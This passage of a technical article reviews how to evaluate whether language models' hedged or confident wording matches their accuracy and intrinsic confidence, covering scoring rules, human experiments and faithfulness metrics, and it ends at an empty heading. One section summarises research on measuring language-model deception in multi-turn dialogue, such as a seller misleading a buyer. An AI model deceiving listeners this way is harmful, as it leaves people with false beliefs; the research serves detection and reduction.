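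People may reconsider a claim simply because someone asks about it twice, so one control group should report twice without seeing any answer. Another group should see the same answers written plainly, to isolate the effect of the wording. Assigning people to groups at random makes the comparison fair.

Comparing groups can replace the first report. Poelitz and colleagues asked each person only once about each move and used the group that read the original messages as the baseline. This prevents people from anchoring on their own earlier answer, but it measures only the average effect, so it can't show whether an answer helped people who started out wrong and misled people who started out right.

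Biswas and colleagues revealed the right answer after every trial to study how people learn about an assistant. In a test of wording, that feedback would change how much people trust the next answer, so it is better to reveal the right answers only at the end and to vary the order of the assistant's answers.

It also helps to ask people what they think the answer said. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, people misread which side the AI had taken in 9.8% of trials. Their beliefs moved away from the AI's actual position in 19.3% of trials, but away from the position they thought it had taken in 12.2%. An evaluator who didn't ask would mistake some of these misreadings for distrust.

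### Scoring the change

Suppose reading an answer raises someone's belief in a claim from 40% to 85%. The log score is log loss with the sign reversed, so higher is better. If the claim is true, the person's log score changes by ln(0.85/0.40), or 0.75 nats. If it is false, the score changes by ln(0.15/0.60), or −1.39 nats.

When an answer moves people from 40% to 85% confidence in a claim, the loss if the claim is false (1.39) is almost twice the gain if it is true (0.75). Such answers therefore help on average only if more than 1.39/(0.75 + 1.39), or about 65%, of the claims are true.

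The same result can be written in terms of KL divergence. Let *a* be the share of these claims that are true, *p* the belief before reading and *q* the belief afterwards. The expected gain is:

*a* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

Adding and subtracting *a* ln *a* + (1 − *a*) ln(1 − *a*) turns this into a difference between two divergences:

expected gain = KL(*a*, *p*) − KL(*a*, *q*)

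The first term is the distance from accuracy to the starting belief, and the second is the distance that remains after reading the answer. An answer helps if it moves people closer to the true frequency, as measured by KL divergence. The next table applies the formula to the example.

| Claims that are true | KL before reading | KL after reading | Expected gain | Average movement toward the truth |
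|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.34 | −0.32 | 0 points |
| 60% | 0.08 | 0.18 | −0.10 | 9 points |
| 70% | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 18 points |
| 85% | 0.43 | 0 | 0.43 | 31.5 points |

Belief shifts by 45 points in every row, so the size of a shift alone says nothing about whether people end up better informed.

Counting movement toward the truth as positive and movement away from it as negative isn't enough either, because the average rewards overstated confidence, as any score based on plain distance does. When 60% of the claims are true, beliefs move an average of 9 points toward the truth. But people should have moved from 40% to 60%, and they overshot so far that their log score is worse than if they hadn't read the answers.

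The Brier score also detects the overshoot. Its expected improvement is (*a* − *p*)² − (*a* − *q*)², which is zero when accuracy is halfway between the two beliefs, here 62.5%. Unlike the log score, it stays finite if someone assigns a true claim a probability of zero. People do report extreme values. In the experiment by Kovach and colleagues, 14% of first reports were between 96% and 100%, more than in any other range of that width. An evaluator who prefers the log score should decide in advance how to cap such reports.

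Kovach and colleagues report accuracy instead, counting a belief as correct if it is on the right side of 50%. Accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.2% after people saw the AI's verdicts. The verdicts themselves were right 76.3% of the time, so people missed most of the improvement they could have made by adopting them. Telling half the participants how accurate the AI was made no significant difference to their final accuracy. This measure misses changes that don't cross 50%, but the researchers collected 60,252 pairs of beliefs, which would be enough to calculate the gain in a proper score as well.

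### When every answer is right

An experiment can show whether wording misleads people only if some of the answers are wrong. Wu and colleagues tested 304 people on factual claims and contested opinions, varying how much detail the AI's responses included and how confident they sounded. Low-confidence responses contained hedges such as "might", high-confidence responses used words such as "undoubtedly", and medium-confidence responses had neither.

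Across both tasks, beliefs moved toward the AI's position by an average of 10.6 points after hedged responses, 15.6 after plain ones and 13.2 after emphatic ones. Plain responses were also more likely than hedged ones to make people change sides, but the researchers found no such effect for emphatic responses. This fits with Rathi and colleagues' finding that people rely on plain answers even more than on emphatic ones.

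The AI was always right on the factual claims, though participants didn't know this. Wu and colleagues chose this design to separate the effect of wording from the effect of errors. Any shift toward the AI's answer therefore brought people closer to the truth, and their accuracy rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. A hedge could only do harm here, by weakening people's belief in a right answer.

The experiment measures only what is lost by hedging a right answer, so it does not show that plain wording informs people best. If plain wording is equally persuasive when the answer is wrong, it will also do the most harm then. Testing a second set of answers, all wrong and written in the same six styles, would measure that side of the trade-off.

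Wu and colleagues also excluded ten people who scored below 50% on the factual claims. Because the AI was always right, this rule could remove people who ignored or distrusted the AI, although excluding ten people probably didn't change the averages much.

### Hedging wrong moves and right ones

Only 36% of the recorded moves that Poelitz and colleagues used were right, so their experiment could show both the benefits and the drawbacks of hedging. In one group, each message included a precise description of the piece the AI had chosen. Two other groups read the same descriptions with hedges added for some moves.

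For one of these groups, the researchers used the answer key to add hedges to 36 wrong moves and no right ones. Acceptance of those wrong moves fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of right moves fell from 79% to 74%, a change that was not statistically significant.

For the other group, the AI's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went. The researchers had asked the model to assign a probability to each available piece, and they added a hedge when those probabilities were spread widely enough. This put hedges on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones:

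| Hedged moves | Accepted without the hedge | Accepted with the hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, chosen with the answer key | 59% | 34% |
| Wrong, chosen by the AI's uncertainty | 57% | 41% |
| Right, chosen by the AI's uncertainty | 87% | 49% |

The fall from 57% to 41% was not statistically significant, and the researchers report the fall from 87% to 49% only descriptively because it rests on 13 moves. If these figures are accurate, someone judging all 42 of these moves would accept about five fewer wrong ones and about five fewer right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to accept a wrong move than to question a right one.

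Such hedges can improve calibration without helping people tell right moves from wrong ones. People who read only the descriptions gave the moves an average 67% chance of being right, when only 36% were. With hedges based on the AI's uncertainty, the average fell to 62%, but the gap between ratings for right and wrong moves also shrank, from 17 points to 9, although this change was not statistically significant. With hedges based on the answer key, the gap was 28 points.

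The participants judged recordings and said what they would do, so their decisions didn't affect the puzzle. A live experiment might give different results, because a person who doubted a move could ask about it and get a better description.

Another approach compares people's judgments with the model's own. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues define a calibration gap, the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence. They also define a discrimination gap, the difference between how well people and the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. People who read the model's default explanations overestimated its accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. Both gaps narrowed when the wording of the explanations reflected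 the model's confidence.

The discrimination gap shows how much of the model's information doesn't reach the reader. If a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones but its readers can't, better wording should help. If the model can't tell them apart either, as was nearly true of the puzzle AI, hedging according to its uncertainty won't help much. Neither gap accounts for what people believed before reading, so a smaller gap doesn't prove that the answers left them better informed.

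Experiments on reliance need to measure the accuracy of the answers for the same reason. Rathi and colleagues gave people difficult geography questions and showed them only the opening of each response, such as "I think it's..." Relying on a firm opening is a mistake if the model's firm answers are often wrong, and models differ in how often they are. In a separate test on exam questions in five languages, 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 49% of Llama-3.1-8B's. Relying equally on both models would be a much worse decision with Llama-3.1-8B.

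### Building the reader into the score

Several research groups have defined good wording by its effect on a listener and trained models to achieve that effect. Training needs far more judgments than people can provide, so all of these groups use language models as listeners.

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts. The model writes a paragraph, and the reader then gets a related question and assigns probabilities to the possible answers. During training, the reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader assigned to the right answer. Training began with paragraphs that summarised many samples from the model, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. In one short biography, the trained version of Llama 2 7B stated 75%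 confidence in its claim that an engineer had been a chief designer in Formula 1.

This reward is closely related to the log-score gain, which also subtracts the score of the reader's starting belief. That starting score is fixed before the model writes anything, so for the same readers and questions, the text with the best final score also has the largest gain. An evaluator can rank models without the reader's first report, but needs it to find out whether reading the text was better than reading nothing.

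Band and colleagues asked human and simulated readers to ignore what they already knew, so their results apply best to people who depend entirely on the model. A paragraph that would help a complete novice could still mislead someone who already has a reasonably accurate belief.

In *LACIE*, by Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, a simulated listener reads the model's answer and accepts or rejects it, instead of making a forecast. The training treats accepting a right answer and rejecting a wrong one as equally good, rejecting a right answer as worse, and accepting a wrong answer as worst. Telling the listener to ignore its own knowledge didn't work well, so the researchers removed the answer from the text, which forced the listener to judge the phrasing.

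A decision is easier to collect than a probability, but it doesn't show any change in belief that fails to cross the threshold for acceptance. Under the ranking of outcomes, the model also gets as much credit for a wrong answer that the listener rejects as for a right answer that the listener accepts. Band and colleagues' reward distinguishes these cases. It is −0.11 when a reader gives the right answer a 90% chance, and −2.30 when a reader rightly doubts a wrong answer but gives the right one only a 10% chance.

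*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies deception in longer conversations, such as one between a house seller and a buyer. An earlier measure, deceptive regret, added up how much the listener's beliefs changed after each of the speaker's turns. It didn't compare those beliefs with the facts, so an honest seller who corrected a buyer's mistakes could score as badly as a dishonest one. Abdulhai and colleagues therefore proposed belief misalignment, which measures how far the listener's beliefs are from the facts after the speaker's turn.

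Suppose the buyer's belief that the house has a garage rises from 50% to 90%. The change is 0.4 under the earlier measure, whether or not there is a garage. The buyer's error, measured as a plain distance from the facts, is 0.1 if there is a garage and 0.9 if there isn't. A plain distance works for detecting false impressions but would be a poor target for teaching a model to express uncertainty.

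### How well simulated listeners match people

Band and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy on trivia questions and report closely matching results for human and simulated readers. However, their model often states its confidence as a percentage, and copying a number is much easier than interpreting "I'm fairly sure". The agreement may be weaker for text that contains only verbal hedges.

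Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested their method on five people, who judged answers to trivia questions as if a teammate had given them. The researchers left out questions whose answers the people already knew. Participants accepted 32 of the model's wrong answers before it was trained (76% of those shown) and 17 afterward (41%). The number of right answers they accepted hardly changed, from 31 to 30.

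The simulated listener was less reliable for measuring how much the training reduced acceptance of right answers, which it greatly overstated. For the same model, the share of right answers that it accepted fell from 76% to 55%, but the share that the five people accepted fell only from 84% to 81%. Part of the benefit may also have come from answering fewer questions instead of from better wording, since the trained model declined to answer 25% of the questions in the automated test, compared with about 1% before training.

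Abdulhai and colleagues report that belief misalignment agrees with human judgments of deception better than the other measures they tried. This result supports using the measure to identify deceptive conversations, but it doesn't establish that the language model estimated the listener's beliefs correctly, because people can agree that a seller was deceptive without agreeing on what the buyer believed.

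Their mathematical description of a listener also assumes that the listener believes almost everything the speaker states, which is more trusting than people tend to be. In the experiment by Kovach and colleagues, people with views of their own moved an average of only 7 points toward the AI's verdict. The two situations aren't equivalent, because a house buyer has less independent evidence than someone looking at a photograph. Even so, simulating a listener with no prior beliefs will probably overestimate how much a single answer changes people's minds.

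A better test would give people and simulated listeners the same claims, record both sets of beliefs before and after each answer, and compare the shifts separately for right and wrong answers. This would show whether the simulation matched people's final beliefs only because both started with similar beliefs. The data from Kovach and colleagues would be a good starting point, since they found large shifts when a verdict contradicted a strong belief and tiny shifts when it confirmed one, and a realistic simulated listener should reproduce both.

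## Comparing a model's words with its own confidence

Grading answers and asking people about their beliefs can show whether a model's wording misleads its audience, but not whether the wording matches the model's own confidence. To measure this match, an evaluator has to estimate the intrinsic confidence of each claim on the same scale as its perceived confidence. The result depends heavily on how the evaluator makes the estimate and averages the scores.

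### Scoring a two-claim answer

The score that Yona and colleagues introduced is one minus the average gap between perceived confidence, which they call decisiveness, and intrinsic confidence. They obtain the two numbers in three steps:

1. Split the response into separate claims, which they call assertions.
2. Ask the model the same question 20 more times, and take the share of new answers that don't contradict each claim as its intrinsic confidence.
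3. Score how sure each claim sounds.

Another language model, Gemini Ultra, extracts the claims, scores their wording and looks for contradictions.

Suppose a model writes about a film, "It came out in 1994, and I think they shot it in Toronto." It sounds 95% sure of the year and 60% sure of the location. Three of the 20 new answers give a different year, so its intrinsic confidence in 1994 is 85%. Only eight mention a location, and two of those name another city. The other 12 don't contradict Toronto, so its intrinsic confidence in Toronto is 90%. The gaps are 10 and 30 points, which average 20, so the response scores 0.80.

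The 12 answers that don't mention a location count in Toronto's favour here, which is hard to defend. Yona and colleagues tested short answers that usually made one claim, so this problem seldom came up. Liu and colleagues use a rule better suited to long answers. A new answer counts as 1 if it supports the claim, 0 if it contradicts it and 0.5 if it does neither. Intrinsic confidence in Toronto is then (6 + 12 × 0.5)/20, or 60%, so the hedge matches it exactly and the response scores 0.95. Ignoring the 12 answers would give 75%.

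Yona and colleagues check whether a model's answers contradict each other, rather than whether they mean the same thing, because models often add detail. If half the answers about Obama's birthplace say "Hawaii" and half say "Honolulu, Hawaii", they differ in meaning, but the difference doesn't show that the model is uncertain, because the answers are compatible.

Averaging over claims can also hide a bad hedge. If the film description included eight more stable, firmly worded claims, its score would rise from 0.80 to 0.96, even if the sentence about Toronto stayed the same.

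Both inputs depend on the judge model too. On 100 examples, Gemini Ultra's confidence scores correlated at 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own labels. Scoring the wording is harder. Liu and colleagues added hedges to 300 answers and compared several judges' scores with people's average ratings of those hedges. Yona and colleagues' setup reached a correlation of only 0.21, compared with 0.67 for the best alternative. A judge that noisy could make a model's hedges look unrelated to its confidence even when they are related.

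### Averaging across confidence levels

A plain average of these scores would be misleadingly high for a model that rarely changes its answers. If the model always sounds certain, its average score equals its average intrinsic confidence, which could be 0.95 on easy questions.

Yona and colleagues therefore use conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). They sort answers into ten equal ranges of intrinsic confidence, average the scores within each range, and average the ten results. This estimates how the model would score if its intrinsic confidence were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5, because the confidence it expresses (100%) would differ from its intrinsic confidence by an average of 50 percentage points.

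They treat 0.5 as the baseline for any wording that ignores confidence, including wording at a random level. That is too low. If every answer sounds equally sure, at a level *d*, the average gap is (*d*² + (1 − *d*)²)/2, so:

cMFG = 1/2 + *d*(1 − *d*)

The following values are new calculations from the definition:

| How sure the answers sound | cMFG |
|---|---|
| Always 100% | 0.50 |
| Always 90% | 0.59 |
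| Always 70% | 0.71 |
| Always 50% | 0.75 |
| A random level between 0% and 100% | 0.67 |
| Rises from 50% to 100% as intrinsic confidence rises from 0% to 100% | 0.75 |
| Equal to intrinsic confidence | 1.00 |

A model that always sounds 50% sure scores 0.75, the same as a model whose wording ranks every answer correctly but which never sounds less than 50% sure. As with FD, the score alone doesn't distinguish useful hedging from uniform caution. Reporting the correlation between perceived and intrinsic confidence across answers would separate them.

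Some confidence ranges may also contain few answers or none. When a range has few answers, five unstable ones out of 1,000 can determine a tenth of the score. With single-claim answers in all ten ranges, cMFG can't fall below 0.2 even for the worst possible wording, because when confidence is near 50%, no wording can be far from it. But Liu and colleagues report several scores below 0.2, including 0.00 for two models on HaluEval, a set of questions about detecting hallucinations. Empty ranges are the most likely explanation, and such scores pull down the models' averages.

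### Where models stand

Yona and colleagues tested five Gemini and GPT models on two sets of factual questions. When the prompt didn't mention uncertainty, none of the models hedged, and cMFG ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. Asking for hedges raised Gemini Ultra's score to 0.70 on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and works. Adding examples of good hedging lowered that score to 0.53 but raised GPT-4's score on the same questions to 0.63, the only other score above 0.6.

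Even in the best cases, the models often hedged stable answers and stated unstable ones firmly. A model that always sounded about 72% sure would also score 0.70.

The broader benchmark by Liu and colleagues covers 16 models and ten question sets, including mathematics, science and common sense. Average cMFG was between 0.36 and 0.54 without a request to express uncertainty, and between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best prompt for each model and question set. Choosing the prompt after seeing the scores somewhat inflates the second range. A model that always sounded 86% sure would also score 0.62.

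Liu and colleagues correlated each model's average decisiveness with its average confidence across question sets and prompts. For 14 of the 16 models, the correlation was between −0.22 and 0.23, so these models didn't reliably sound less sure on the question sets where their answers were less stable.

Their own method, MetaFaith, did better by using a system prompt that describes the model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedges. On PopQA, GPT-4o-Mini scored 0.57 with a simple request for hedges, about 0.69 with a prompt that kept the examples but not the description, and 0.75 with both. The examples alone account for about two thirds of the gain. People preferred MetaFaith's responses to those from the simple request 83% of the time.

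But a model that expressed 50% confidence in every answer would also score exactly 0.75. I don't think GPT-4o-Mini was doing that, and a preference for its responses makes it less likely. Still, Liu and colleagues' main measures for these prompts, cMFG and accuracy, can't rule it out.

### Three estimates for the same reasoning

Reasoning models write a long series of steps, called a trace, before giving an answer. Two traces for the same question may share few steps, so an evaluator can't just check whether a second trace repeats a step from the first. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* compares three ways of estimating confidence in each step, using seven models and five sets of problems in mathematics, science, law and other kinds of reasoning.

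The first estimate uses token probabilities. It is higher when the model gives one candidate for the next token a much higher probability than the others. The second also uses the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it calculates while processing text, to measure how relevant each step is to the next. Low confidence at one step lowers this estimate for later steps. For the third, the researchers give the model its trace up to a given step and have it continue ten times. The estimate is the share of continuations consistent with the original step. They test at most 20 steps per trace to limit computation.

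The table compares results for two of the models. HLE is a set of very hard expert questions. The correlations cover all the models and measure how closely each estimate followed the wording from step to step.

| Estimate | QwQ-32B's confidence on HLE | Faithfulness, DeepSeek-R1-8B | Faithfulness, QwQ-32B | Correlation with wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 61% | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
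| Hidden states | 82% | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Repeated continuations | 70% | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.16 |

QwQ-32B's reasoning steps on HLE sounded 55% sure on average. That is close to the estimate of its confidence from token probabilities, but 27 points below the estimate from hidden states. DeepSeek-R1-8B scores as more faithful than QwQ-32B under two of the three estimates, and slightly less faithful under the third.

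Some of this disagreement comes from the scales. The token estimate is a raw value divided by 8 and capped at 1, rather than a probability. A raw value of 6 becomes 75%, but dividing by 10 would make it 60% and change the gap for that step by 15 points, with no change in the model or its words. Correlations avoid most of this problem because they don't require the two scales to match.

The token estimate's higher correlation doesn't prove that it is the best measure of confidence. It averages over all the tokens in a step, including the hedges. If a model is less predictable when it writes "wait, maybe", those words will lower the estimate they are supposed to be compared with.

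The faithfulness scores in the table can't be compared with Liu and colleagues' either. Confidence in reasoning traces tends to stay within a narrow range, so the researchers use a variant, cMFG\*, that averages only over the range a model uses. This avoids empty ranges but makes a high score easier to get. A model whose confidence runs from 50% to 90% would score about 0.90 if it always sounded 70% sure.

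Comparisons within the study are more informative. The researchers compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a version trained on long reasoning traces, using graduate-level science questions. Average decisiveness fell from 96% to 58% in the trained version, while confidence estimated from hidden states rose only from 91% to 93%. Faithfulness fell from 0.88 to 0.64. The trained version wrote about ten times as much, with more hesitation and self-correction, but the added doubt was mostly in the wording, so a phrase like "hmm, let me reconsider" is not a reliable sign that the model is wavering.

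Prompts adapted from MetaFaith improved accuracy in some cases but left average faithfulness almost unchanged under all three estimates. However, these scores describe the whole reasoning trace, and a model could express doubt throughout but still convey its confidence faithfully in its final answer.

### Testing a summary against the samples

All these methods reduce a model's uncertainty about a claim to one number. Suppose two models each give 1994 in 60% of their answers. The first gives 1995 in the remaining 40%, while the second spreads the rest over eight years. "Probably 1994" fits both equally well, but a reader checking the date would want to know that the first model has only one serious alternative.

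*Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging a response by how well it summarizes all the answers the model might give. For a question about the main city of France, for example, a good summary gives Paris 75% but also mentions Toulouse and Marseille. The paper's measure, SelfReflect, tests whether the summary is as useful as a sample of answers for predicting the model's next answer, a property called predictive sufficiency in statistics.

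Comparing probabilities for whole answers is difficult, so SelfReflect compares predictions of single words:

1. Sample 50 answers from the model and obtain the summary to be tested.
2. Sample another 50 answers and hide one word at a time, skipping words such as "the".
3. Have a judge model predict the hidden word from the rest of the answer and the summary.
4. Have it predict the same word from the rest of the answer and the first 50 samples.
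5. Measure the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of predictions and average it over words, answers and questions.

Kirchhof and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the predictions match for every hidden word if and only if the summary is predictively sufficient. Lower scores are therefore better, and a score of zero is perfect.

As an illustration, suppose the hidden word is the city. From the samples, the judge predicts Paris with 75% probability, Toulouse with 15% and Marseille with 10%. From the summary "It's Paris", it predicts them with 97%, 2% and 1%. If all different words count as equally far apart, the distance is 0.22, the probability that would have to move from Paris to the other cities. A summary that led to 78%, 13% and 9% would have a distance of only 0.03. (The real procedure also flattens the predictions, to allow for synonyms.)

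Like FD, SelfReflect measures a distance between distributions, but it uses the model's samples where FD uses a grade.

SelfReflect was good at detecting missing information. It ranked complete summaries above ones that left out some possibilities or details in 94% of cases, whereas a language model asked to rate the summaries did so in only 48%. SelfReflect was less reliable at detecting whether a summary conveyed how likely each possibility was, which matters most for hedging. It ranked "most likely A, but could be B" above a plain "A or B" in 74% of cases. When people chose between pairs of summaries, SelfReflect agreed with the majority almost as well as individual people agreed with one another (0.69 compared with 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement).

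Kirchhof and colleagues then tested whether 16 models could describe their own range of answers. The next table gives scores for two of them, multiplied by 1,000:

| Response | Qwen2.5 72B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 91 | 100 |
| Summary on request | 94 | 113 |
| Summary after step-by-step reasoning | 96 | 120 |
| Summary of 20 samples | 84 | 96 |

Both models scored worse when asked for a summary than when they gave a plain answer. Asking for a summary did not improve any of the 16 models' scores by more than 2 points, with or without reasoning. Giving the models 20 sampled answers to summarise improved the scores of 15 of the 16. The models could describe a set of answers they were shown, but not the set they were likely to produce.

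Part of the reason is that a plain answer is an ideal summary when all the samples agree, as they did on half the questions for Qwen2.5 72B. When that model reasoned first, it suggested several answers on 36% of questions even though its samples agreed. The extra possibilities seem to have come from the request to think of some, not from real instability.

SelfReflect scores mean little without a baseline, and scoring one set of 1,000 questions took 67 minutes on eight A100 graphics processors. A summary made by pasting 50 sampled answers together would probably score very well, so Kirchhof and colleagues recommend also reporting the length of summaries. For ordinary short answers, the gap between perceived and intrinsic confidence takes less compute to measure and is easier to interpret. SelfReflect is more useful when the alternative answers matter, as in a list of possible diagnoses.

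### Hedges with a private meaning

Scoring decisiveness by human standards could wrongly penalize a model that uses hedges consistently but differently from people. Suppose a model writes "perhaps" only when 90% of its samples agree and "I believe" only when 50% do. Readers would misunderstand these hedges, but they could learn what each one means, or software could translate them.

*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tests this possibility with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 question sets. For each model and question set, the researchers define a hedge's meaning as the model's average intrinsic confidence over the sentences that contain that hedge. They treat sentences with no hedge as a separate category.

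If a model used hedges consistently, the confidence that went with each hedge on one group of questions would predict the model's confidence on another. The average error of these predictions was 8 to 16 points within a question set and 12 to 29 points across sets, depending on the model. Part of the problem across sets is that, for most models, the same hedge tended to go with higher confidence on question sets where the model was more accurate. A reader would therefore need to know how hard the questions were to interpret "I think".

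A model's different hedges also corresponded to similar levels of confidence. Within a question set, the standard deviation of these levels was only 8% to 29% of their mean. If a model's hedges average 80% confidence, a standard deviation of 20% of the mean would put most of them roughly between 64% and 96%. The two newest Gemini models had the smallest prediction errors, but mainly because their hedges varied the least in meaning, at 8%.

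The most favourable result is that models ranked their hedges fairly consistently. For 11 of the 13 models, the average correlation between rankings on different question sets was at least 0.68. But much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Without the no-hedge category, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it barely changed for Qwen3-1.7B.

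The private-code defence mostly fails, but a reader can still learn something from whether these models hedge at all. Evaluations could reasonably score this separately, since a model may be fairly good at deciding when to hedge but poor at choosing the words.

The study also adds to the doubt about what a rising cMFG means. A metacognitive prompt of the kind used in MetaFaith, designed to make wording more faithful by human standards, reduced the variation among hedges for all four models tested with it, from 29% to 13% for Llama 3.1 8B. This made the hedges harder to tell apart by the models' own standards.

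### Commitment to an answer

Confident words may also express commitment to an answer rather than belief that it is correct. Someone who has to choose between two dates might say "1994, final answer" to show they have decided, while thinking 1994 only slightly more likely than 1995. A language model might do something similar, since each part of its response depends on what it has already written, including its answer.

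Suppose a model answers the same question 20 times, giving 1994 in 11 samples and 1995 in nine, always firmly. If readers take the firm wording to mean 95% confidence, the gap for 1994 is 40 points, because only 55% of the samples give that answer. The wording will mislead readers whatever it was meant to express. But the model may have a usable estimate of its uncertainty that it would give if asked at a different point. In that case, training it to estimate better would address the wrong problem.

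Yona, Geva and Matias define confidence through behaviour, so an evaluator can check it without deciding whether a language model has beliefs. On their definition, "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. Most people understand the phrase differently, and an evaluator still has to decide what "asked again" involves.

Where sampling starts affects the confidence estimates for reasoning models. If a trace reaches the answer 1994 in its second step, continuations from the tenth step may all give 1994, for a confidence near 100%. Fresh answers sampled from the question might give 1994 only 55% of the time. Continuations measure how consistently the model keeps to the reasoning it has already produced, while fresh answers also reflect how easily it could have reasoned differently. Comparing the two would give a rough measure of the model's commitment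 to its earlier reasoning.

A more direct test is to ask the model how likely 1994 is before it answers, then insert an answer into its response and ask the same question again. The evaluator should choose the inserted answer at random, because a model that reaches 1994 through its own reasoning may have found good evidence for it. If its stated probability for 1994 rises from 55% to 90% just because the date appears as its own answer, the extra 35 points reflect commitment to that answer. Presenting the same date as another person's suggestion would show how much of the rise comes from seeing the date.

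## When calibration and faithfulness conflict

A model can give the same answers consistently even when many of them are wrong, and then its stated confidence cannot be both faithful and calibrated. Suppose its intrinsic confidence is 95% for every answer in a group of history questions, but only 60% of those answers are right. Sounding 95% sure would be faithful but would overstate the model's accuracy by 35 points, while sounding 60% sure would be calibrated but would understate its intrinsic confidence by the same amount.

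### The smallest possible total

Let *c* be intrinsic confidence, *a* accuracy and *w* the perceived confidence of the wording. The difference *c* − *a* equals (*c* − *w*) + (*w* − *a*), and the size of a sum can't exceed the sum of the sizes. Therefore:

|*c* − *w*| + |*w* − *a*| ≥ |*c* − *a*|

The distance between intrinsic confidence and accuracy is a floor under the two gaps combined. Here are the gaps for the history questions, in percentage points:

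| How sure the words sound | Gap from the model's confidence | Gap from accuracy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| 95% | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| 75% | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| 60% | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| 50% | 45 | 10 | 55 |

When stated confidence is between 60% and 95%, any change that improves calibration reduces faithfulness by the same amount, and vice versa. Outside that range the two don't conflict. Lowering stated confidence from 100% to 95%, for example, improves both. Models that aren't asked to hedge tend to sound almost certain regardless of how consistent their sampled answers are, so many of them could improve on both standards before the two conflict.

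The floor reaches zero only when intrinsic confidence is calibrated, meaning that it equals accuracy at every level. Intrinsic confidence is often miscalibrated. In the RALC experiment, agreement among samples exceeded accuracy by 18 points on MMLU.

Ordinary ECE can make a method appear to beat the floor. If we add an equal number of geography questions with an intrinsic confidence of 55% and an accuracy of 70%, the floors for the two groups are 35 and 15 points, which average 25. If every answer sounds 65% sure, ECE is zero, because 65% of all the answers are right, and stated confidence differs from intrinsic confidence by only 20 points on average. The total falls below the floor because ECE merges a group that sounds 5 points too sure with one that sounds 5 points too cautious. Measuring accuracy separately at each level of intrinsic confidence adds back the missing 5 points.

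### A floor that moves with the measurement

Intrinsic confidence depends on how an evaluator samples the model, so the floor does too. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) raised the sampling temperature of Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to forecast news events, from 0.2 to about 1.6. The share of samples giving the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, while accuracy stayed near 37% and the model's stated probability stayed near 50%.

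The stated 50% was 16 points below the agreement among samples at the lowest temperature and 20 points above it at about 1.6. The same statements would count as too cautious when tested at the lowest temperature and too confident at the higher one. Between those temperatures, average agreement must have passed through 37%, where it equals average accuracy, although the model had learned nothing.

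Confidence based on token probabilities has a similar problem. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four question sets, keeping each answer and its grade fixed and changing only the text before the answer. The average token probability was 15% when the answer followed a bare question and 73% when it followed the prompt that had produced it, which asked for a guess and a probability.

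The token probabilities had an average ECE of 0.31 with both prompts. After the bare question, average confidence was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, but after the longer prompt it was above accuracy in all 20. An evaluator who wants the model's words to match its intrinsic confidence would therefore recommend much more hedging under one prompt than under the other. Any claim about a trade-off between calibration and faithfulness should state the prompt and temperature used to estimate intrinsic confidence.

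### What happens when methods aim at accuracy

Liu and colleagues tested whether methods designed to improve calibration also make wording more faithful. They applied three methods to four models on four question sets, always with a prompt that asked for hedges. Temperature scaling adjusts confidence with one number fitted to graded answers. Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) has the model set out relevant facts and reflect on them before it gives its confidence. Shifting Attention to Relevance (SAR) estimates uncertainty from tokens, giving less weight to irrelevant ones. The scores below are cMFG, which measures faithfulness with equal weight on each range of intrinsic confidence.

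| Method | Range of cMFG across the 16 tests |
|---|---|
| Request for hedges alone | 0.51 to 0.62 |
| With temperature scaling | 0.47 to 0.69 |
| With FaR | 0.17 to 0.29 |
| With SAR | 0.10 to 0.17 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that calibration methods can harm faithfulness. Faithfulness scores fall sharply with both FaR and SAR, but every SAR score is below 0.2, the minimum when a model's answers cover all ten confidence ranges. Something besides wording, such as empty ranges, must therefore have contributed. SAR also estimates uncertainty rather than rewording answers, so the confidence estimate may have changed more than the words did.

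Temperature scaling is the most established of the three, and its results don't show a general conflict. It raised cMFG in eight tests, lowered it in five and left it unchanged in three. The average rose from 0.56 to 0.58.

Liu and colleagues also compared cMFG with the Brier score across question sets and prompts. For all 16 models in their main benchmark, higher faithfulness was correlated with a worse Brier score, with correlations from 0.04 to 0.66. Their Brier score compares accuracy with the model's intrinsic confidence, not with its wording, so these correlations don't establish a trade-off between faithful and calibrated wording. Difficult questions could also produce the pattern, since for several models faithfulness was higher where accuracy was lower.

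### Rewarding both at once

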